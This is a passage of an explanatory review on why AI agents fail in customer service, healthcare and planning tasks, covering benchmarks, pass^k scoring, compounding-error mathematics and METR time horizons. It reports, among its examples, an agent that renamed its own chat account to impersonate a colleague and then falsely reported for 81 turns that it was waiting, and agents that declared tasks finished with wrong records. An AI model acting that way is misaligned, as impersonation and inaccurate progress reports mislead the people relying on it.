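# The fragility of AI agents in healthcare, sales and planning: the evidence on how errors spread

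## What these agents do and what "fragile" means

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action such as a database search, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or reaches a limit. Agents now carry out long software tasks, but engineers and researchers often call the same agents fragile when they handle insurance authorisations, customer records or schedules. To test that judgement, we need to know what an agent does in these jobs, how testers score it, and which of several meanings of "fragile" applies.

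### One return, from request to record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, built around an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

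The model cannot read the shop's records directly. A program called the harness assembles the text the model reads, executes the tool calls the model writes and determines when the run ends. An agent is the model and the harness together. The text begins with the shop's written policy. The model can call fifteen tools, seven of which change records.

A correct run goes roughly like this. The agent asks Davis for her name and zip code and uses a lookup tool to find her customer ID. It uses the ID to fetch her profile and order, then checks that the order's status is "delivered", because the shop only takes back delivered orders. It looks up the prices of other pet beds and chairs and calculates that she would get back $54.04 from the return or $41.64 from the exchange. The policy allows one return or one exchange per order, so the agent asks her to choose, and she picks the return. The agent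 lists the details, waits for an explicit "yes", and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card to refund.

Everything before that last call only read from the database, and the agent could have repeated or corrected any of it. The return is a one-way step. It moves the order to "return requested", and none of the seven writing tools moves it back to "delivered". An agent that filed the return as soon as Davis mentioned the bottle would have taken the exchange away from her for good. (A change of home address, by contrast, the agent can simply change again.)

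The shop's software enforces some of the business rules. For example, it returns an error message if a payment card isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules are written only in the policy. In the second τ-bench setting, an airline, the cancellation tool works whether or not the passenger is entitled to cancel, so only the agent can prevent a wrongful cancellation, by applying the policy correctly.

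Insurance work has more steps that cannot be undone. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates prior authorisation, in which a hospital asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Once the agent has submitted the papers or passed the case on, it cannot edit or repeat that step.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which people ordinarily call mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. A fault is a wrong decision or input. An error is the wrong state that the fault leaves behind, in the agent's working text or in a database. A failure is a task result that does not meet the requirement.

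Suppose a shop has two customers named Daniel Kim, and the agent picks the wrong one from the search results. That choice is the fault, and the wrong ID now in the agent's working text is the error. The agent fetches that customer's orders, finds a kettle, checks that it was delivered, computes the refund, gets a "yes" from the Daniel Kim in the chat (who also bought a kettle) and files the return. Each step is correct given the ID, but the agent has issued a refund on a stranger's account, which is the failure. Error propagation is this reuse of a wrong state by later steps.

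An invented ID may do less harm than a real one that belongs to somebody else, because the lookup returns "not found" and the agent can try again. Yao and colleagues found that gpt-4o, the strongest model they tested, averaged 0.46 calls with non-existent IDs per retail task, but these errors don't always make the task fail. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, includes more harmful errors. In many failures, the agent chose the right kind of tool but passed it the wrong values, and some of these left wrong records in the company's systems.

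Wang and colleagues retell a run from a simulated software company that shows the whole chain. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The error occurred in the office chat rather than in the software work, and resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have undone the renaming.

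### How testers score a run

A trajectory is the record of one run, with every message, tool call and result in order. Most benchmarks of office work grade only the result at the end of the trajectory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a flight booking to explain why. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. A final-state check compares the records at the end with the correct ones, including records that should not have changed. In the Davis task, the agent passes if its messages contain both sums and the only change to the records is the return of the bottle to the right card.

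The check doesn't cover the steps the agent took. An agent that files the return without waiting for the "yes" breaks the shop's policy and still passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that does nothing can also pass, because some tasks should leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. In the original 2024 tests, the best model, gpt-4o, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks.

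Agents also vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task and report up to three numbers. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For example, two hypothetical agents could both average 60% on ten refund tasks. The steady agent always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing each task.

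| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |

For the erratic agent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 and pass^3 is 0.6³ = 0.216. A programmer who can test three attempts and keep one that works might prefer this agent. But a customer gets only one attempt, so a shop that handles the same request from thousands of customers needs every attempt to work.

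To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c,k)/C(n,k), and average it over all tasks. For example, a task with four successes in five runs has a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. On the retail tasks, gpt-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model was more reliable on some tasks than on others.

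Repeating a conversation hundreds of times with real customers would be slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays the customer. This simulated user has private instructions, like those for Mei Davis, and cannot see the agent's tool calls. It also introduces error into the scores. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated user's most common mistake was giving out information before the agent asked for it, which left the agent with less to do.

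Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced simulated customers with real people on 18 retail tasks. With American participants, gpt-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time. Some simulated users are more reliable. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark where agents ask users for help, changing the simulator moved scores by a standard deviation of about two points, and a manual review found 4 wrong replies in 312. A gap of a few points between two business benchmarks may still come from the simulated customers.

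### Four meanings of "fragile"

People use the word for at least four different findings.

The simplest sense of "fragile" is low average success, meaning that the agent completes few of its tasks. Strictly, this is weakness rather than fragility. An agent that fails the same four tasks every time is easy to plan around, because its owner can avoid giving it those tasks.

Yao and colleagues used the phrase "fragile nature" to describe agents' inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same task. The agents' success rate was lower when they had to succeed on all eight attempts (pass^8) than on a single attempt (pass@1).

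Decline with length means that agents succeed less often as the horizon, the number of dependent steps a task needs, grows. In the same retail tests, success was lower on tasks that required more changes to the database, an early sign of this decline.

An agent is sensitive to small changes if it completes a task in one wording or data format but fails it in another. For example, it may handle a customer's request when the customer writes "cancel my subscription" but fail when the customer writes "end my plan".

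An agent is fragile if its success falls steeply when a task is repeated, made longer or changed slightly, whatever its average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, their score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools break at random. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, a customer service test,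 and very small on GAIA, which tests general research tasks with web pages and files, so inconsistency is not limited to customer service.

### Who makes the judgement

Much of the talk of fragility comes from people who build agents. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article from February, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, as saying that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". He adds that long-range planning is weak and that many agents have poor memory or none, though he expects agents to improve as methods of measuring them improve. Anadkat is describing agents in general, while Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, distinguishes between domains in the same article. He says that coding and mathematics are structured enough for deeper automation,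 but that in most business processes the effort of making an agent reliable often outweighs the benefit. Both men speak from experience and offer no measurements.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness on healthcare administration, and the best completed 28.0% of the tasks. They expect agents to fall similarly short in other work that has many rules, passes between roles and includes steps that can't be undone. They call this a hypothesis, and they tested only healthcare tasks.

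### The case against the tasks and the tools

Critics attribute much of the gap to badly made tests and to software that leaves too much to the model. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the trajectories of 13 agents on the 50 τ-bench airline tasks and found defects in 25 of the tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means that on average the agents still didn't succeed in all five attempts on most of the sound tasks. Grading can also make agents look better than they are. Two models with about the same pass^5 differed fourfold in how often a pushy customer talked them into an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

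Some rules have no single right reading. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger pay for a better cabin, and it is unclear whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and found that such gaps affected seven of 50 airline tasks and none of 114 retail tasks. The retail policy has gaps too, but the shop's software closes them, because once the agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the software blocks further changes. Dropping the seven tasks raises GPT-5's score on the airline tasks from 60.0% to 64.5%, which removes about a ninth of its shortfall from a perfect score. Cao suggests that complex rules are hard to build into tools, so the agent has to apply them, but concedes that two domains are too few to separate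 the effect of the rules from that of the tools.

Better tooling helps. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed rule checks around the model raised success on the airline tasks by 12.4 points. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 research tools and traced most of the confirmed failures to the data service or the code that connects it. Few came from how the agent read the results. The sample was illustrative rather than representative.

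Other evidence suggests that the tests and the tools explain only some of the failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate web pages, classified 122 as genuine, and attributed 15.3% to the grader or a broken task. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), successful and failed runs on ServiceNow, a workplace software platform, had similar rates of tool errors, so the agents generally recovered from those errors and failed for other reasons. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared five tool interfaces for office agents and found that the kinds of failure varied more between benchmarks than between interfaces.

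## How small errors compound: the mathematics

Warnings like Anadkat's, about agents that get 95% of their steps right, usually rest on a short calculation. It assumes that an agent gets each of a task's H steps right with probability r, regardless of what happened before, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability r^H. For 20 steps at 95%, this is 0.95^20, or 36%. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right does about equally well on a task of 100 steps, since 0.99^100 is 37%.

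*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, H = ln(s)/ln(r). An agent's success drops to 50% after about 14 steps if r is 95%, 69 steps if r is 99%, and 138 steps if r is 99.5%. The last improvement, half a percentage point, would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Sinha and colleagues read the formula as good news about progress, though others usually cite it as bad news about long tasks. Both readings assume that steps are independent and equally hard, and that any error makes the whole task fail. Real agents depart from all three assumptions, in some ways that raise success above what the formula predicts and in others that lower it.

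### Repairing errors

Some errors, such as a lookup with an invented customer ID, do no lasting harm if the agent repairs them at once. Let c be the share of errors it repairs this way. Each step does lasting damage with probability (1 − r)(1 − c), and the agent completes the task with probability [1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)]^H. If it errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs. The table keeps the error rate at 5% and varies the share of errors repaired.

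| Errors repaired at once | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |

Going from 80% to 95% repaired helps as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1.25% would.

Measured repair rates vary widely. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from errors, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on τ²-bench and on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns. A second language model judged the steps and found that Qwen3-8B later corrected only 18.7% of its wrong ones. An agent with that repair rate and a 5% error rate would complete a 20-step task 44% of the time. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models and counted a failed goal as recovered if the agent passed one of its next three checks on the same goal. Average recovery was 84.4% at the benchmark's 64K workload and 69.6% at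 its much larger 1M workload. The two papers count recovery too differently to compare their models, but *SkillHorizon*'s results show that the repair rate, c, can fall as the work grows. The share of failures left unrepaired rose from 15.6% to 30.4%, which has the same effect in the formula as nearly doubling the error rate.

An error may also become permanent before the agent repairs it. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 40% chance of repairing an existing error, and the error has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The agent eventually repairs 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, of its errors. Now suppose the task has more steps that can't be undone, such as filing a return or submitting papers to an insurer, and the chance of an error becoming permanent rises to 40%. The agent then repairs only half of its errors, although it still has a 40% chance of repairing an error at each step. The same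 agent could therefore fail more often at one kind of work than another, even if it made errors equally often in both.

An agent can complete a very long task if repair is good enough. Under r^H, it would need to err less than about once in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that completed a disk-moving puzzle of this length by splitting it into single moves and having several model calls vote on each. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Every move in the puzzle follows a fixed rule, and the system can vote before the move takes effect, but an insurance appeal is harder to divide into steps like these.

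### Unequal and dependent steps

When steps differ in difficulty, the success rate is the product of their separate probabilities, so one hard step can affect it more than the number of steps does. Suppose a task has 20 steps with an average success rate of 95%, but one step succeeds only half the time and the other 19 each succeed 97.4% of the time. The agent completes this task about 30% of the time. Removing the hard step would raise that to about 60%, while removing any other step would barely change it.

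Differences between tasks raise the average completion rate. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half, for an average of 95%. It completes 48% of 20-step tasks (82% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones), compared with 36% if it got 95% of steps right in every task.

Accuracy may also change during a task. An agent that starts at 99% and loses a tenth of a percentage point with every step completes 50 steps 17% of the time, compared with 61% for an agent that stays at 99%. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate late in a long task even when their earlier answers were all correct. Part of this decline comes from the length of the text the model has to read rather than the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that a harness can keep the text short during a long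 task by summarising earlier work, though this may lose a detail.

Sinha and colleagues also found that models err more often when the text contains their own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoid it. Self-conditioning doesn't change r^H, because that formula already counts the task as failed after the first error. It does hurt agents that could otherwise have recovered, because each error makes further errors more likely and so leaves them more to repair.

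At a given average accuracy r, a positive correlation between errors raises the chance that two steps both succeed, because that chance is r² plus the covariance between them. In the extreme case, an agent gets either every step of a task right or every step wrong, and at r = 95% it completes 95% of tasks of any length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than r^H. Correlation does make the number of errors per run more variable, but the conclusion does not follow, because correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. Other kinds of dependence can lower success, for instance when a series of correct steps fills the working text and makes the next step harder.

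### Errors that grow linearly

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that error grows at most linearly over a series of tool calls, and they say this rules out exponential failure.

The proof concerns distortion, a score between 0 and 1 for each answer the model gives. In the standard setting, half of the score depends on how many noun phrases the answer shares with a reference answer, and half on the distance between the two texts in a numerical representation of meaning. Cumulative distortion is the sum of these scores. Since no score exceeds 1, the sum over T calls cannot exceed T, so by definition it grows at most linearly.

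The harder part of the proof shows that, with high probability, the total distortion stays within a multiple of √T of its expected value. The best forecast of that total, updated after every call, is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. If no single call can move the forecast by more than a fixed amount, a standard inequality gives the √T bound. To obtain that fixed amount, Fan and colleagues assume that an answer's influence on later answers shrinks by a constant factor at every step. This assumption excludes the case of the two Daniel Kims, where a wrong customer ID affects every later call at full strength.

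The bound is also loose. With the paper's standard shrinking factor of 0.7, the theorem allows the sum over ten calls to exceed its expected value by more than 30 at 95% confidence, although the sum cannot be larger than 10. Fan and colleagues used a tighter estimate for their experiments. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions using chains of up to 60 calls to tools that returned stored results. Distortion rose by about 0.5 per call.

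Fan and colleagues did not grade whether any task succeeded, and a linear growth of errors is compatible with an exponential fall in success. In the r^H model, the expected number of errors is (1 − r)H, which is linear in H. At 95% accuracy, an agent can expect one error in 20 steps and five in 100 steps, while its chance of making no errors falls from 36% to 0.6%. The distortion score also has little to do with an error's consequences. A correct answer in different words adds to the distortion, whereas one wrong digit in an account number may add very little and still make the whole task fail. When they gave all the weight to meaning and none to matching phrases, distortion fell by 80%, but only the scoring had changed. Their advice to check facts against a trusted source about every nine steps follows from the factor of 0.7, which they had also used to generate the chains of questions.

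### Measuring tasks in human time

Comparing r^H with real agents requires counting steps, but the size of a step varies, and one agent may use a single command where another uses five. Wang and colleagues add that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80, so a long run may be a result of errors as well as a cause of them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by human working time instead. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR expects the agent to complete with 50% probability. The agent usually works several times faster than the human. METR's current set has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid experts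 to do the work and averaged the times of their successful attempts; for the rest, it relies on estimates. It has found very different horizons in other domains.

Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

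The estimates are noisy for the most capable models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to show where it fails, and METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also found that other reasonable choices of curve shorten the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which many businesses would care about more, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

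### Ord's half-life and its revision

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that one number per agent, its hazard rate, could explain METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord suggested that it is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then declines exponentially, as in r^H but with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

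The proposal also predicts the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Horizons were then doubling every seven months. At that rate, agents would need about four years to reach a 99% success rate on tasks they could already complete half the time.

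Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He offered the constant hazard as a baseline and did not claim it was exact. Humans in METR's data already departed from it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

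In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. The new evidence was a set of fits to METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. If k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in its first minute. Every model had a k below 1, with values clustered around 0.6, and the human value was about 0.37. The table uses these values to compare agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

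| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, so the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability are shorter. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds with a constant hazard (k = 1) and about 3 seconds with a k of 0.6.

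METR's own curve, however, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, likewise found that four reasonable models fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts of future progress.

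### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

A falling hazard rate can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. Suppose that agents have a 1% chance of failing at each step on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and that neither rate changes. Of all runs, 63% survive the first ten steps. Of those, 75% survive the next ten, and 83% of the remainder survive the ten after that. The hazard seems to fall only because runs on the hard tasks fail early. Easy tasks make up half of the runs at the start, 72% of the survivors after ten steps and 87% after twenty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

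*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever β is 1 or less, METR's curve is mathematically identical to some mixture of constant hazards. Zhao then allowed the hazard within each task to rise or fall in the Weibull manner, with tasks differing only in a multiplier for difficulty, and found that any k equal to or greater than β can produce exactly the same horizon curve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6, so its hazard could fall, stay constant or rise within a task without changing the curve, and measuring the curve more precisely would not settle which. The Weibull fits behind Ord's revision correctly describe the whole collection of tasks, but they cannot be used to infer how the hazard changes as an agent works through one task.

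Repeated runs of the same task can also show whether the hazard changes during the task. In the example above, two runs of a ten-step task both succeed with probability 0.99^20 if the task is easy and 0.9^20 if it is hard, which averages 47%. Single runs of 20-step tasks have the same success rate. With constant hazards, the chance that two runs both succeed (pass^2) therefore equals the single-run success rate (pass@1) at twice the length. If the hazard falls during a task, doubling the length less than doubles the accumulated risk, so pass^2 matches pass@1 at more than twice the length. If the hazard rises, they match at less than twice the length. In Zhao's model the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original, so k can be estimated from the ratio of the two lengths.

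Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of runs, the original with 170 tasks and a larger one with 228, which METR (2026) introduced when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the original set, GPT-5's pass^2 on tasks of a given length matched its pass@1 on tasks only about 1.2 times as long, which corresponds to a k of 3.7 and a steeply rising hazard. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. This helps to explain the small ratio, because if one run of a task succeeds, a second usually does too, so requiring two successes lowers the score very little.

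No model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of Zhao's analyses. The evidence for a rising hazard depends on the data used. In the original set, the 95% intervals of all five leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) pointed to a rise. In the larger set, nine of ten models did so when Zhao compared all pairs of runs. When he used only pairs from batches started at different times, three of the five models he could test showed a rise. None of the ten did when he used only tasks whose times METR had measured with real people rather than estimated.

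These results assume that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that success follows METR's curve. The data cannot confirm these assumptions. Runs that start together may not be independent, because they could share a broken server, for example, and fail together. That would make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Comparing separate batches removes only part of this problem, and Zhao's check for it would usually miss a modest correlation.

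The most important assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour task. No METR task exists in two lengths, so nobody can check this with METR's data. Without this assumption, a simpler explanation for the rising k is that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Longer tasks may be more likely to require a skill the agent lacks. Such an agent would fail the same tasks on every attempt, which would show a lack of skill rather than fragility.

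Zhao proposes distinguishing between these explanations by cutting one task to several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

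## Experiments that lengthen the task

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, but this alone does not show that length makes them fail. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of 24 models on tasks that need chains of tools, accuracy was 39% on tasks with one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks with up to five steps, 31% of those with six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. Both benchmarks use different tasks at each length, so the longer ones may be harder for other reasons. In *DynamicMCPBench*, for example, the tasks with the lowest accuracy (about 14%) required the agent to choose among servers as well as combine several steps.

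*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures task length by the number of actions in a reference solution, rather than in the agent's own run, because errors can make a run longer. It also measures length relative to other tasks in the same family. Success still fell as tasks got longer across 120 tasks, but the paper does not treat length as the proven cause, because longer tasks may also involve more searching, more changes of state or stricter safety rules.

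Running one task at several lengths, as Zhao proposes, removes many of these differences. If the added steps are the same kind as the original ones, an agent that can do the short version has all the skills the long version needs. Its extra failures must then come from something that builds up, such as separate small errors, the effects of earlier errors, or the growing amount of text. Researchers have mostly run such experiments on artificial tasks, where they can add a step without making it harder than the others.

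### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed one of the simplest such tasks. They give a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task supplies the plan (the words) and all the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

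The models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

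The researchers separated the effect of longer text from self-conditioning, the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes, by replacing its earlier answers with artificial ones and varying the share that were wrong. If accuracy at turn 100 is low even when every earlier answer is correct, the length of the text must be responsible. Any further drop when earlier answers are wrong comes from the mistakes. Both effects appeared. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers grew. Increasing model size therefore largely solved the problem of long text, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

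Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. They were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern. The models' earlier reasoning is also removed from the context between turns, so they may handle each turn independently. Prompting models to check their previous totals worked less well, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

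Reasoning also let models take many more steps within one turn. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while large models that answered without reasoning first managed at most about six. Under the r^H formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

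### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Later experiments suggest that reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, from the model family that withstood mistakes in the running sum, fell from 65% to 41% on one set of problems after a single wrong solution. Stronger models lost less. After one wrong solution, GPT-5 dropped at most about six points on any of the four sets of problems, and Gemini 3 Pro at most four.

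The difference between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A wrong solution offers a plausible approach to the same problem the model has to solve, whereas a wrong total is irrelevant to looking up the next word. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure. An agent that retries a failed step is in a similar position. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that mistakes in the text can lead models to fail problems they had been confident about. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still tended to do best on the problems they had done best on before, but GPT-4.1 showed little of this pattern.

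This effect is harder to measure in agents. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. But an agent may also repeat a mistake simply because the step is hard. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The same problem affects this comparison, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later.

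An agent's mistakes may also remain in a database, where editing the text of its history does not correct them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this using tasks in which an agent fills the empty slots in a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value. They then edited the history and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue, measuring the share of the next few unfinished slots that ended up correct.

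| History given to the model | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |

Hiding the mistake made the models do worse, even though the rewritten history contained the right answer. This may be because the rewrite made an unfinished slot look finished. But most of the loss was on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The helpful note also requires the correct value, which may not be available to the software managing a real agent's history.

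They found a similar effect in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When a change to the database had not taken effect, models completed 45% of tasks if the tool reported a failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. Such mismatches also arose without tampering in the grid tasks. In the 1,350 original runs, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

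### Four tasks at up to 32 steps

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine models on four kinds of task, with lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A program checked every answer exactly. In Ledger, the model tracks several account balances through a series of transactions. In Refchain, it follows the value of one variable among distracting assignments, and in Cipher, it applies a series of edits to a short string. ToolQA is the only task in which the model chooses its own tool calls. The model must follow a hidden chain by inspecting each point to find the next, so it cannot plan the whole route in advance.

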